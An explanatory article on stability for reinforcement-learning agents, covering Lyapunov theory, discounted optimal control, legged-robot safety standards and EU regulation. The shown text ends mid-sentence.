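# Stability requirements for reinforcement-learning agents that act in the real world

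## What stability means for an agent that learns from reward

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act by trial and error. After each action the program receives a number, called the reward, and over many attempts it changes its behaviour to increase the total reward. Engineers use the method to teach legged robots to walk, and AI companies use it to train language models that operate software. In both cases each action changes the situation the next action must deal with, so a small error can affect what happens later. Stability concerns whether such an error dies out, lingers or grows.

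Control theory, the branch of engineering that studies feedback, took its exact definitions of stability from the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov's 1892 thesis. Reinforcement learning instead aims to maximize the sum of rewards, and behavior that earns more reward is not always more stable.

### The agent and its loop

Suppose an agent must keep a pole upright on a cart to which it is hinged. The *state* is the set of variables that describe the system at one moment, here the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and turning rate. The *action* is whatever the agent can set, here the force on the cart. The *dynamics* are the rule that turns the current state and action into the next state. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to write this rule. Reinforcement learning researchers draw the next state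 from a probability distribution that depends on the current state and action, while control engineers use a fixed function of the state and action and add a disturbance.

A *policy* is the learned rule that maps what the agent observes to an action. If an agent balancing a pole on a cart reads the pole's angle before each push, the policy and the cart form a *closed loop*, because each push changes the angle that the policy uses to choose the next one. An agent that applied a fixed list of forces would run in *open loop*. Stability is a property of the policy and the cart together, so a policy that steadies the pole on one cart may topple it on a heavier one.

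The *value function*, which defines the agent's goal, is the expected total of future rewards from a given state under a given policy. This total weights a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, where the *discount factor* γ is a number between 0 and 1, so nearer rewards count for more. Control engineers usually minimise costs, which are rewards with the sign reversed.

The goal of maximizing reward does not explicitly include stability. *KCRL* (2022), a paper on building stability constraints into learned policies, says that stability is usually handled implicitly, because an unstable system tends to run up high costs and training therefore tends to steer away from it. This tendency does not guarantee stability. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) tabulates the closed-loop guarantees that come with each family of learning methods. It lists "none intrinsic"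 for model-free reinforcement learning, which learns without a model of the dynamics.

### A system with one number

The smallest useful example has a single number for its state:

s' = 2s + a

Consider a system that follows s' = 2s + a, where s is the distance from a target at 0, a is the action, and s' is the state one step later. With no action, the error doubles at every step, much as a pole keeps tipping once it starts to fall. Suppose training produces the policy a = −ks. Substituting it gives s' = (2 − k)s, so the factor 2 − k determines whether the error grows or shrinks.

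| Policy | Next state | Path from s = 1 | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = −0.9s | 1.1s | 1.1, 1.21, 1.33 … | unstable |
| a = −s | s | 1, 1, 1 … | stable, not asymptotically |
| a = −1.5s | 0.5s | 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 … | asymptotically stable |
| a = −2.5s | −0.5s | −0.5, 0.25, −0.125 … | asymptotically stable |
| a = −3s | −s | −1, 1, −1 … | stable, not asymptotically |
| a = −3.1s | −1.1s | −1.1, 1.21, −1.33 … | unstable |

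The policy a = −1.5s halves the error at each step. The policy a = −0.9s always pushes in the right direction, but too weakly, so the error grows by 10% per step. The policy a = −3.1s pushes too hard, so the state oscillates around the target by growing amounts.

The last column uses the textbook definitions. *Off Policy Lyapunov Stability in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives them for continuous time, and they also apply to discrete steps. A target is *stable* if for every distance ε > 0 there is a distance δ > 0 such that any trajectory that starts within δ of the target stays within ε of it forever. It is *asymptotically stable* if, in addition, every trajectory that starts close enough converges to the target. Under a = −1.5s, the choice δ = ε works. Under a = −0.9s, no δ works. For example, if ε = 1 and the trajectory starts at 0.001, the error passes 1 at the 73rd step. After ten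 steps the error is still below 0.003, so a short test of this policy would miss the instability.

The total reward does not always show whether a policy is stable. Suppose the state follows s′ = 2s + a, the reward at each step is −s², and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Starting from s = 1, the discounted return is about −1.29 under the stable policy a = −1.5s and minus infinity under the unstable policy a = −0.9s. With a small enough γ, however, the second return is also finite, even though the state still grows without bound.

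### Lyapunov's test

Following trajectories by hand works for one number and a straight-line rule. For a robot with dozens of joints it is hopeless, and Lyapunov's method does without it. The method looks for an energy-like function V of the state and checks what one step of the closed loop does to it. With the target at 0, the conditions are:

- V(0) = 0;
- V(s) > 0 for every other state;
- V(s') − V(s) < 0 for every state other than the target, where s' is the state that the closed loop reaches from s.

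A function V that meets all three conditions is a *Lyapunov function*, and it proves asymptotic stability. If V merely never rises, the proof gives stability without convergence, and Vernade and colleagues use the name for this weaker case as well. A trajectory that starts at a low value of V can never reach a state where V is higher, so it stays in a region around the target. Since V drops everywhere except at the target, the trajectory has nowhere else to settle. Schoellig and colleagues close the gaps in this sketch by requiring that V lie between two functions that increase with the distance to the target, and that each drop in V be at least as large as a third such function.

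Try V = s² on the example. Under a = −1.5s the next state is 0.5s, so

V(s') − V(s) = 0.25s² − s² = −0.75s²,

which is negative for every s other than 0. V is a Lyapunov function for this policy. Under a = −0.9s the same sum is 1.21s² − s² = +0.21s², so V rises at every step and proves nothing.

A candidate Lyapunov function that fails does not in general prove instability. For example, two variables that update by x' = 0.5x + 10y and y' = 0.5y both shrink toward zero eventually, but the state (0, 1) first moves to (10, 0.5), so x² + y² rises from 1 to about 100. The function x² + 200y² falls at every step, which proves that the system is stable. There is no general method for finding such a function for nonlinear systems, and Vernade and colleagues write that constructing Lyapunov functions has been a main occupation of adaptive control, the study of controllers that retune themselves, for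 the past three decades.

### Starting points and disturbances

Real motors have limited power, so suppose the action in the example cannot exceed 1 in either direction. The agent then applies −1.5s where it can and full power where it cannot. From s = 0.9, the state moves through 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3 towards zero. From s = 1.1, it moves through 1.2, 1.4 and 1.8 and keeps growing, even though the motor opposes it at full power. The *region of attraction* is the set of starting states from which the system returns to its target, and here it is the interval between −1 and 1. Better training cannot widen it, because at s = 1 the motor's full power only just cancels the growth.

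Saying only that a policy "is stable" means little. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, recommends stating the domain, assumptions and kind of convergence with every stability claim. A Lyapunov function that meets its conditions near the target does not establish stability for starting states further away. Checking the conditions at sampled training points is also not enough, because they have to hold at every state in the region.

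The definitions so far describe one disturbance followed by peace. Wind, friction and bumps keep coming. Put the motor limit aside, add a push w to the halving policy, so that s' = 0.5s + w, and let w never exceed 0.1 in size. The error no longer goes to zero, but after k steps it is at most

0.5^k · |s₀| + 0.2,

where s₀ is the starting state. The first term fades with time. The second stays, and it is proportional to the largest push. Control theorists call this bounded response to disturbance *input-to-state stability*. In the general definition that Schoellig and colleagues give, the distance from the target never exceeds the sum of two terms, one that depends on the start and fades to zero and one that depends only on the largest disturbance. They count the error of a learned model as part of the disturbance, which makes the notion useful for agents whose picture of the system comes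 from limited data.

Lyapunov's test can easily be adapted so that V can rise when the push w is large compared with the state s, as long as V falls when s is far from zero. For V = s², the change in V over one step is at most −0.5s² + 2w².

### Random systems

Many reinforcement-learning policies choose actions partly at random, and sensors and the environment add noise. This randomness often makes it impossible to guarantee stability for every trajectory, so the definitions use averages instead.

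Let w be random and independent from step to step, with mean zero and a fixed variance. Under the halving policy, the average of s² settles at four thirds of that variance. Schoellig and colleagues call such a system mean-square bounded. The matching Lyapunov condition holds in expectation. The average change in V is −0.75s² plus the variance, so V tends to fall whenever the state is far enough from the target. Under a = −0.9s, even a state that starts exactly on the target becomes unstable, because the first random push moves it off the target and the 10% growth per step then amplifies the deviation.

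A stricter notion, *mean-square stability*, requires the average squared distance to go to zero. *Reinforcement Learning for Control with Probabilistic Stability Guarantee* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines it for every start within some fixed distance of the target. Constant noise rules it out, but it remains possible when the randomness fades near the target, as with a motor that delivers a varying fraction of each command. If that fraction averages 1, the policy a = −1.5s is mean-square stable as long as the variance of the fraction stays below one third. With a larger variance, the loop is not mean-square stable, even though the motor is right on average. Any guarantee in expectation also leaves room for a rare large excursion in a particular run.

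### When the target moves

*Stabilization Learning* (2026) describes the target as a set of desired states to which the system should converge, so it need not be a single point. For a drone on a planned path, the target is a moving point, and the standard method is to study the error between the drone's position and where it should be at that moment. If the policy halves this error at each step, the earlier mathematics applies with the error in place of s.

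A walking robot repeats a cycle of states, called a *limit cycle*, so it needs a different kind of stability, *orbital stability*. This means that the robot returns to the cycle after a small disturbance, such as a shove. It may then be half a step behind where it would have been, which is acceptable.

To test for orbital stability, engineers look at the robot's state only once per stride, for instance when a certain foot strikes the ground. The *Poincaré map* takes the state at one strike to the state at the next. A steady gait repeats itself, so it is a fixed point of this map, and engineers can test the stability of that point instead of the whole cycle. *Learning Quadruped Walking from Seconds of Demonstration* (2026) gives the usual test, which approximates the map near the fixed point by a linear one and computes its eigenvalues, the factors by which small deviations in particular directions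 multiply from stride to stride. The gait is orbitally stable if all of them are below 1 in magnitude. In the one-number example, the only such factor is 2 − k. *CLF-RL* (2025), a method for training walking robots, uses the same map to motivate its reward.

Werner, Esteban and colleagues (2026), in *HALO*, applied these ideas to policies trained with reinforcement learning, including one for the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot. The robot's state at each footfall has 59 numbers, too many for a direct search. They trained a neural network to compress the state to 12 numbers, learned the stride-to-stride map in the compressed space, and built a quadratic Lyapunov function there. From it they derived an estimated region of attraction, drew 2,000 states from that region, converted them back to full robot states and ran the simulator. Across their systems, the robot kept going from about 99.9% of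 these states. The humanoid kept going from only about 75.6% of states taken from a plain grid over a surrounding box.

The estimate is impressive for a policy trained with no stability requirement, but it is still an estimate. A starting state passed if the robot stayed above a set height for 150 steps, which is a weaker condition than converging to the gait. Applying the result from the compressed model to the full robot also requires assuming that the remaining deviations die out fast enough.

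### Safety and robustness are separate questions

Stability describes where a system ends up and how far it strays, but not what lies in between. Suppose the system s' = 2s + a has a wall at s = −0.3, which the state must never pass. From s = 0.8, the policy a = −1.5s brings the state to 0.4, then 0.2 and so on, never reaching the wall. The policy a = −2.5s takes it to −0.4, through the wall. The system is asymptotically stable under both policies, and V = s² falls by the same amount under each.

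Safety in this sense means that the state stays within a permitted set for all time. Schoellig and colleagues base it on *forward invariance*, which means that every trajectory that starts inside a set remains inside it. With the motor limit of 1 from before and a permitted band from −1.5 to 1.5, the state 1.2 is permitted but not safe, because no available action can keep it from passing 1.5 two steps later. From a start between −1 and 1, the motor is strong enough to follow the policy a = −s, which holds the error constant. The state then never leaves the band, but any initial error never shrinks.

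Robustness is stability that holds across a range of models and disturbances. Suppose the true coefficient in the example is some number g near 2. The policy a = −1.5s gives the factor g − 1.5, so it keeps the target asymptotically stable for any g between 0.5 and 2.5. The policy a = −1.1s also works at g = 2, where it shrinks the error by 10% a step, but it fails once g reaches 2.1, which is only 5% higher. Robustness to one kind of change does not guarantee robustness to another. If each action arrives one step late, even the policy a = −1.5s makes the error grow. *Physical AI* states more generally that no controller is robust to uncertainty that nobody has specified.

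### Three things called stability

Everything above concerns *closed-loop stability*, the behaviour of a policy together with the system it acts on. Researchers who work with learning agents also use "stability" for two other properties, and evidence of one is easily mistaken for evidence of another.

A robot's control policy can be fully trained and still lack closed-loop stability. *Dynamics-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Agile and Energy-Efficient Locomotion* (2026) reports this for a one-legged hopping quadcopter that could not hold a steady hop. The baseline policy, trained with a standard reward for following a motion, produced erratic thrust, and the robot's states varied widely from one jump to the next. The policy had already converged, so more training of the same kind evidently would not have fixed the problem.

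*Learning stability* means that further training does not make the policy, or the network behind it, diverge, collapse or lose what it could do. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes one failure, in which a network that trains well at step 100 may be unable to learn at step 100,000. This is usually called loss of plasticity, which Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) define in *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* as losing the ability to learn adaptively from new data. The survey lists several mechanisms, including units that stop responding to any input and weights that keep growing. It also describes an experiment by Nikishin and colleagues in which 100 steps of excessive early updates harmed an agent for hundreds of thousands of steps.

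Training can also become unstable because many algorithms update their estimate of a state's value from their own estimate for the next state, so errors can circulate between the two. In *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026) trained agents on three simulated control tasks with added noise. In the hardest settings, the agents failed mainly because of this instability in their value estimates rather than a gradual loss of plasticity.

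A mathematical guarantee about how well an agent learns may not show that the system it controls is stable. Han and colleagues reviewed theorems on how reinforcement learning performs with limited data and found that they typically bound the discounted reward but do not address closed-loop stability. Sometimes a weaker definition of stability, based on reward, is sensible. *Context Assembly as the Controlled Variable* (2026) studies a learned controller that decides what information a language model receives, and counts it as stable over a period if expected reward does not fall, apart from noise. The paper states that this is much weaker than Lyapunov's asymptotic stability.

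*Behavioural consistency* means that a software agent behaves similarly across repeated runs, long tasks and small changes in conditions. An agent that books flights or edits files has no obvious target state and no agreed distance from one, so a Lyapunov function has little to measure. Researchers instead test consistency by repeating tasks. An agent fails this test if, for example, it completes a task on Monday and fails the identical task on Tuesday. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) reports ten runs of a strong agent, built on OpenAI's GPT-5, on each task in a benchmark. The agent succeeded at least once on about 78% of the tasks and all ten times on about 36%, so the outcome varied between runs on about 42% of them.

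In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) define an agent's consistency on a task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs in which it succeeds. An agent that succeeds in four of five runs scores 0.36, and one that succeeds in all five or in none scores 1. Because an agent that always fails gets a perfect score, the score only makes sense next to a success rate. They ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times per task on two benchmarks and found low outcome consistency throughout. The agents tended to choose the same kinds of action from run to run, but in a different order.

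## What standards and laws require

A company that sells a walking robot has to satisfy written rules, few of which use "stability" in the mathematical sense. Some of these rules are standards, which are technical documents that companies follow voluntarily unless a law or a customer makes them binding. Laws such as the European Union's AI Act bind everyone who sells in the territory, but they tend to be general and leave the technical detail to standards.

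### Robots that need power to stay upright

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is writing its first safety standard for robots that have to balance actively. The draft, ISO/CD 25785-1, *Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, covers machines with "actively controlled stability", meaning robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. Two-legged, four-legged and wheeled balancing robots can all qualify. In control terms, these machines are unstable in open loop, like the pole on the cart. The definition does not specify how well they must balance.

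The ISO draft covers robots only at industrial sites that exclude the public or restrict its access, so it applies to a humanoid that carries boxes in a closed warehouse but not to the same humanoid in a shop. It also leaves out robots that people ride, wear or steer entirely by remote control, as well as road vehicles, aircraft and floor cleaners. It does not address the hazards of extreme climates, vertical surfaces or explosive atmospheres. A planned second part will cover how to integrate these robots into particular applications.

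Work on the draft has moved fairly quickly. The British trade association MTA circulated the proposal for comment until April 2025, and the Serbian standards institute ISS's catalogue entry, *Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, shows a working draft that June. A parallel European project began in January 2026, according to the German standards institute DIN's project page, *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability*. By June 2026 ISO had opened consultation on the committee draft (stage 30.20). National bodies still have to vote on a later draft before publication, so nobody can yet certify a robot to this standard.

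### Why switching off is not enough

An emergency stop on a factory robot arm usually cuts the power and clamps the joints, and the arm stays in place because it is bolted to the floor. *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025) explains why this does not work for a robot on two legs. The report, from a study group at the IEEE, the professional association of electrical engineers, advises assuming that any locked pose is unstable. In the earlier example s' = 2s + a, switching off means a = 0, and the error then doubles at every step. The average humanoid in the group's market survey is 163 cm tall and weighs 66 kg, so a fall can hurt someone the robot was not touching.

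The group sketches five levels of response to an emergency stop, a fault or a loss of power:

- At level 0 the robot cuts power to all its components.
- At level 1 brakes absorb its energy.
- At level 2 it curls up, which shrinks the area it can hit.
- At level 3 it senses its surroundings and moves to a safe state. A sublevel adds enough reserve power in the joints to do this after the main supply fails.
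- At level 4 it always moves in such a way that a sudden collapse would miss the people nearby.

Levels 2 and 3 need a working controller after someone presses the stop button, so balance control becomes part of the safety system and has to meet the requirements for one. It also conflicts with a common requirement in safety standards that a stop must introduce no new hazards. A robot stopped mid-stride may have to take another step or throw out an arm to stay upright, and the arm can hit somebody.

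Most existing standards assume a base that does not tip over by itself. ISO 13482, for personal care robots, calls for designers to minimise overturning and falling, and refers them to stability tests for wheelchairs. Prather and Keller point out that these tests do not cover robots that balance themselves or move their own feet. A revision is under way, and the enquiry on the draft closed in November 2024, according to iTeh Standards' *Safety requirements for service robots* (2024).

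ISO 10218 covers industrial robots. According to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025), a revision spelled out safety requirements that earlier editions had only implied and incorporated the rules for robots working beside people. MTA notes that the standard does not address the risks of a robot moving around. Its limits on how hard a robot may press against a person come from single arms on a steady base, and the study group considers the equivalent limits for humanoids completely unknown.

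The American standard R15.08-1, for industrial mobile robots, is the only safety standard the group found that does not exclude legged machines. It requires stable operation during travel, but its validation methods cover only one cause of tipping, a load that is too heavy or too far from the base. They do not cover a shove from a passer-by or a badly placed foot.

Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, reviewed 121 studies and likewise found that standards lag behind the technology. Most of the studies dealt with physical safety, and fewer with standardisation.

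### Failures per hour

A *safety function* detects a hazard and brings the machine to a safe state. For example, a light curtain stops a press before a hand reaches it. Engineers grade these functions by their probability of failing dangerously in an hour of operation. The grades are called *safety integrity levels* (SIL) in the general standard IEC 61508 and *performance levels* (PL) in the machinery standard ISO 13849.

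| Dangerous failures per hour | Average time between failures at that rate | PL | SIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 to 100,000 hours | a | none |
| 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 100,000 to 330,000 hours | b | 1 |
| 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 330,000 to 1 million hours | c | 1 |
| 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 1 to 10 million hours | d | 2 |
| 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 10 to 100 million hours | e | 3 |

SIL 4, which is ten times stricter than SIL 3, is not used for machinery. According to Prather and Keller, ISO 10218 typically requires PL d for the highest-risk functions of industrial robots, or SIL 2 with hardware that can tolerate one fault. At the highest failure rate these levels allow, a function fails dangerously on average once in a million hours, or 114 years of nonstop running. A fleet of 1,000 such robots running nonstop would have about nine dangerous failures a year.

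Designers normally calculate these figures from the known failure rates of relays, sensors and processors, and allow for redundancy. No comparable table exists for the outputs of a neural network, so a direct demonstration would mean running the robots and counting. Suppose dangerous failures occur independently at a constant rate λ per hour. The probability of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). To show with 95% confidence that λ is below one in a million, this probability must be at most 5% when λ = 10⁻⁶:

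T ≥ ln(20) / 10⁻⁶ ≈ 3 million hours.

One hundred robots running nonstop accumulate 876,000 hours a year, so they would need 3.4 years without a dangerous failure. If one failure occurs, the requirement rises to about 4.7 million hours, or 5.4 years. The same fleet would need 34 years to demonstrate the strict end of PL d.

Even this calculation favors the manufacturer, because it assumes that the policy stays the same throughout and that test conditions resemble working conditions. Retraining produces a different controller and, strictly speaking, restarts the count. Trials on physical robots, which tend to count falls and human interventions, are far too short for such a demonstration.

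The study group's more basic objection is that a rate per hour is the wrong unit for balance. Hardware wears out over time, but whether a robot recovers from a disturbance depends on its posture, its load, the floor and the size of the push. It can fall when nothing has broken. A robot that recovers from 999 out of 1,000 hard shoves would fall, on average, once in 24,000 hours if it were shoved once a day. In a crowded aisle with ten shoves an hour, it would fall once in 100 hours, 240 times as often, with the same policy and hardware.

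Prather and Keller therefore favour success rates for stated behaviours in stated conditions. They cite the car industry's ISO 21448, which covers harm that occurs without a malfunction. A success rate is also much easier to demonstrate. About 3,000 independent shoves in a row without a fall would show, with 95% confidence, that the robot falls less than once per 1,000 shoves. This result applies only to shoves like those in the test.

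### Tests and measures of balance

For a robot that picks up, carries and sets down loads in a factory, the group suggests six tests.

| Test | What the robot does | Examples of what testers measure |
|---|---|---|
| Static balance | Holds a pose on flat, sloping or uneven ground while testers push and pull it | Largest force withstood, sway angle, recovery time |
| Dynamic walking | Crosses varied terrain with obstacles | Stumbles and falls, speed, variation in steps |
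| Load carrying | Stands and moves with different payloads | Largest payload, falls under load |
| Manipulation | Picks, places and assembles while balancing | Accuracy, stability margin |
| Fall recovery | Responds after testers destabilise it or make it fall | Impact force, recovery rate, final pose |
| Human interaction | Hands over objects or guides a person | Contact force, stability margin, comfort ratings |

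Falls are a late sign of trouble, so the group also wants measures of how close a robot is to falling at a given moment. One candidate is the *instantaneous capture point*, the spot on the ground where the robot would have to place its foot to come to rest. In the simplest model, a point mass at constant height h on a weightless leg, this spot is v/√(g/h) ahead of the mass, where v is the forward speed and g is the acceleration due to gravity. For a mass 0.9 m up that moves at 0.5 m/s, the distance is about 0.15 m. The robot can stop without stepping if the front of its foot reaches at least that far; otherwise it has to step to avoid falling. The edge of the foot is a limit like the motor limit in the earlier example.

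The capture point, like most of the other measures on the group's list, describes a single instant. A rule that no movement may destabilise the robot also requires a forecast. Some walking controllers already make one by checking that the robot can always reach a spot where its next step would steady it. Prather and Keller regard this check as a minimum condition. A buyer cannot use it to judge which of two robots is more stable.

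They also concede that nobody has proved that a robot which passes the tests will do equally well at work, and there are more combinations of task, terrain and disturbance than anyone could write tests for. They therefore want the manufacturer first to demonstrate that the robot can do a task safely, and then to build in some guarantee that it will, such as a stability constraint in the controller. They expect the guarantee to be harder to provide for complex controllers, including learned policies, because assessors find it difficult to work out what risk these pose. Pass marks for the tests have not yet been set.

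Jin (2026), in *Первый в мире стандарт для шагающих роботов*, reports the publication of an international test standard for legged robots that covers stairs, slopes and obstacles. The title matches part 5 of ISO 18646, which the study group had described as nearly finished a year earlier. Buyers could use such tests to compare robots, but performance tests do not by themselves set a limit on how often a robot may fall near people.

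China plans to make some standards mandatory. Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) reported in August that the country's industry ministry had proposed at least 100 key standards for humanoids by 2028. *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求*, by 周 and 张 (2026), reports that on 2 December the ministry announced a week of public comment on plans for mandatory national standards, including one on mechanical safety. These are plans to write or revise standards, so it is too early to know what the standards will require of a balance controller.

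### European law on systems that keep learning

The AI Act's main technical duties apply to "high-risk" systems. Article 15 requires providers to design these systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their life. The systems must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its environment. Providers may use measures such as backup and fail-safe plans to achieve this. The article sets no numerical threshold.

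Article 15 requires providers of systems that continue to learn after sale to remove, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence the inputs to future operations, which the law calls "feedback loops". For example, a warehouse robot might learn from a few bad runs to avoid a certain aisle, and then gather no new data there to correct the mistake. The provision fits that case well. It fits less clearly when a policy's updates make a robot arm oscillate, because an oscillation is not a bias in the ordinary sense. The general duty of robustness looks like the better basis there. The provision does not apply to a policy that stopped learning before sale, even though such a policy still works in a closed loop.

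None of these duties applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act, which include safety components in road traffic and in the supply of electricity, gas, water and heating. It postponed them to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

Under the same amendment, Article 15 no longer applies directly to machinery, which includes most industrial robots. The European Commission must now add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation that apply by 2 August 2028. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a notice from KAN, the German commission for occupational safety and standardisation, describes this change as a late proposal that long remained contentious.

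The Machinery Regulation itself applies from 20 January 2027, as EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains. It requires machinery to be "stable enough to avoid overturning, falling or uncontrolled movements", and a two-legged robot can meet that only through its controller. It also has specific rules for "self-evolving behaviour":

- The manufacturer's risk assessment must include hazards that it can foresee from the way the behaviour is meant to evolve.
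- The control system must not make the machine act outside its defined task and movement space.
- People must be able to correct the machine at all times.
- The machine must allow the recording of data on safety-related decisions.

Another rule on control systems forbids changes to settings or rules, including changes the machine generates while learning, if they could lead to a hazardous situation. An agent that learns while operating goes through many policies before it settles on a good one, and this rule requires all of them to be safe.

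An independent body must assess machine learning with self-evolving behaviour if it performs a safety function. The regulation does not define "self-evolving", so it is unclear whether the term covers a policy that learned in a simulator and no longer changes. Engineers already disagree about whether to freeze policies in service. The legal question also matters under the AI Act, because Article 6(1) treats AI in a product as high-risk only if the product needs outside assessment. A manufacturer who established that a frozen policy is not self-evolving might therefore avoid both the assessment and the high-risk requirements.

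A second dispute concerns what counts as a safety component. The European Parliament and Council included any component whose failure endangers people, which ought to cover a learned policy that keeps a heavy robot upright among workers. They excluded AI used only for convenience or to optimise performance in ways unrelated to safety. In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, Ståhl and Romani (2026) worry that narrowing the definition further could leave out systems such as AI-supported braking.

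Ståhl and Romani also argue that the move to the Machinery Regulation leaves workers' safeguards uncertain until August 2028. Manufacturers may rely on standards written for the AI Act until the new requirements arrive, but Ståhl and Romani object that standards cannot create protections the law does not guarantee. Their objection is fair for the AI-specific duties, but the gap is smaller for stability because the rules on overturning and self-evolving behaviour still take effect in January 2027.

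Aviation is regulated separately, but the European Parliament and Council told the Commission to take the AI Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes aviation rules for AI safety components. The EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, had already published machine learning guidance in 2024 that asks applicants to examine two kinds of stability. The learning algorithm should produce a similar model when the training data change slightly, and the trained model should give similar outputs when its inputs change slightly. Neither is the same as closed-loop stability. The policy a = −0.9s from the earlier example responds smoothly to small changes in the state, but the closed loop is unstable.

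## When an optimal policy stabilises a system and when it does not

Suppose training finds the policy with the lowest total cost. If every future step counts equally, this policy usually stabilises the system, provided that the cost penalises every deviation from the target and at least one policy has a finite total cost. But most reinforcement learning uses a discount factor below 1, so later steps count less, and even the best policy can leave the system unstable.

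### The linear-quadratic regulator

The clearest case is the *linear-quadratic regulator*. The next state is As + Ba, where s and a are now lists of numbers and A and B are fixed matrices. Each step has cost sᵀQs + aᵀRa, where the designer chooses the matrix Q to penalise distance from the target and the matrix R to penalise effort. Vernade and colleagues explain that the best policy is then linear, a = −Ks, and that its total cost from state s is quadratic, J(s) = sᵀPs. The matrix P solves the algebraic Riccati equation.

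For the one-number system s' = 2s + a with cost s² + a², the calculation fits on a few lines. If J(s) = Ps², the best action minimises s² + a² + P(2s + a)², which gives

a = −2P/(1 + P) · s and P = 1 + 4P/(1 + P).

The positive solution is P = 2 + √5, or about 4.24. The best policy is therefore about a = −1.62s, and the error shrinks to 38% of its previous size at each step.

The proof of stability is even shorter. The total cost from s is the cost c(s, a) of the current step plus the total cost from the next state:

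J(s) = c(s, a) + J(s'), so J(s') − J(s) = −c(s, a).

This is the *Bellman equation* for the optimal policy. J is zero at the target and positive elsewhere, and it falls at each step by exactly the cost of that step. J is therefore a Lyapunov function, and the policy is asymptotically stable.

The argument hardly depends on the matrices, so it extends to many nonlinear systems, but it holds only where J is finite. With the motor limit of 1 from the earlier example, J is finite only for starting states between −1 and 1, which make up the region of attraction.

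Guaranteeing stability also requires a cost that penalises every deviation. *Stability-Constrained Markov Decision Processes Using MPC* (Zanon, Gros and Palladino, 2021) gives a counterexample for the system s' = 2s + a, in which only the action has a cost. The optimal policy is to do nothing, because its total cost is zero, the lowest possible, but any initial error then doubles at every step. This happens for every discount factor, including 1.

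### What the discount factor changes

With a discount factor γ below 1, the Bellman equation becomes J(s) = c(s, a) + γJ(s'). The change in J over one step is now

J(s') − J(s) = (1 − γ)J(s') − c(s, a).

The new term is positive, so J can rise along an optimal path. Zanon and colleagues solve the example with cost s² + a² for every γ. Their formulas give these values:

| γ | Optimal policy | Next state | Discounted cost J(s) |
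|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a = −1.62s | 0.38s | 4.24s² |
| 0.9 | a = −1.58s | 0.42s | 4.16s² |
| 0.5 | a = −1.28s | 0.72s | 3.56s² |
| 1/3 | a = −s | s | 3s² |
| 0.3 | a = −0.92s | 1.08s | 2.84s² |
| 0.1 | a = −0.27s | 1.73s | 1.53s² |

The optimal policy stabilises the system only if γ exceeds 1/3. At γ = 0.3 the error grows by 8% a step. Starting from s = 1, J rises from 2.84 to 3.31 after one step, although the agent acts optimally. Pushing harder would add more to J now than it would remove later, because γ discounts later steps so heavily. Adding random noise to the system does not change the optimal policy, so the threshold stays the same.

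The discounted cost equals the undiscounted cost of a system in which every step also multiplies the state by √γ, because γ^t · s² is the square of γ^(t/2) · s. De Brusse, Daafouz and colleagues (2025) point out in *Discounted LQR* that J is always a Lyapunov function for the system with this added shrinkage, but need not be one for the real system.

A lemma in *Wasserstein Policy Gradient for Entropy-Regularized Linear-Quadratic Control* (2026) shows that, for linear systems whose cost penalises every deviation, the discounted cost is finite if and only if the system is stable after its dynamics are scaled by √γ. The error in the real system can therefore grow by any factor below 1/√γ per step. At γ = 0.99, this allows growth of about 0.5% per step. A robot that acts 50 times a second could then double its error about every three seconds and still have a finite cost.

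### Why a weak penalty on the state raises the threshold

An action costs something immediately, and its benefit is a smaller penalty on later states. If the designer makes that penalty smaller, the same action pays off only when the future counts for more. With the cost qs² + a², the optimal policy for s' = 2s + a is stable only if

γ > 1/(2 + q).

For q = 10 the threshold is 0.08, for q = 1 it is 1/3, and as q approaches zero it rises towards 1/2.

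The effect is much larger for a system that is only slightly unstable per step, as is typical when the controller acts hundreds of times a second. If the error grows by a factor g per step without control, the threshold is (g − 1)/(q + g(g − 1)). For g = 1.01 and q = 1, the threshold is about 0.01, so almost any discount factor works, but with the same g and q = 0.0001, it rises to 0.98. A discount factor that works with one reward can therefore fail after a designer rescales the reward's terms to make the robot move more gently.

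### Conditions that guarantee stability

Postoyan, Buşoniu and colleagues proved in 2017 that the optimal policy stabilises a linear system if the discount factor γ is close enough to 1. As de Brusse and colleagues explain, the result relies on the standard assumptions of *stabilisability* (some linear policy can stabilise the system) and *detectability* (any motion that would grow affects the cost).

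An engineer who has already fixed γ needs to check whether the optimal policy for that value stabilises the system. If the matrices A and B are known, the engineer can compute the eigenvalues of the closed loop and check that they are all below 1 in magnitude. An agent that has learned only J needs a test that uses J. An older test of this kind requires Q − (1 − γ)P to be positive definite, which for a single number means positive. In the example with q = 1, this holds only for γ above 0.75, although the optimal policy stabilises the system for any γ above 1/3.

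De Brusse and colleagues prove that a weaker condition is enough:

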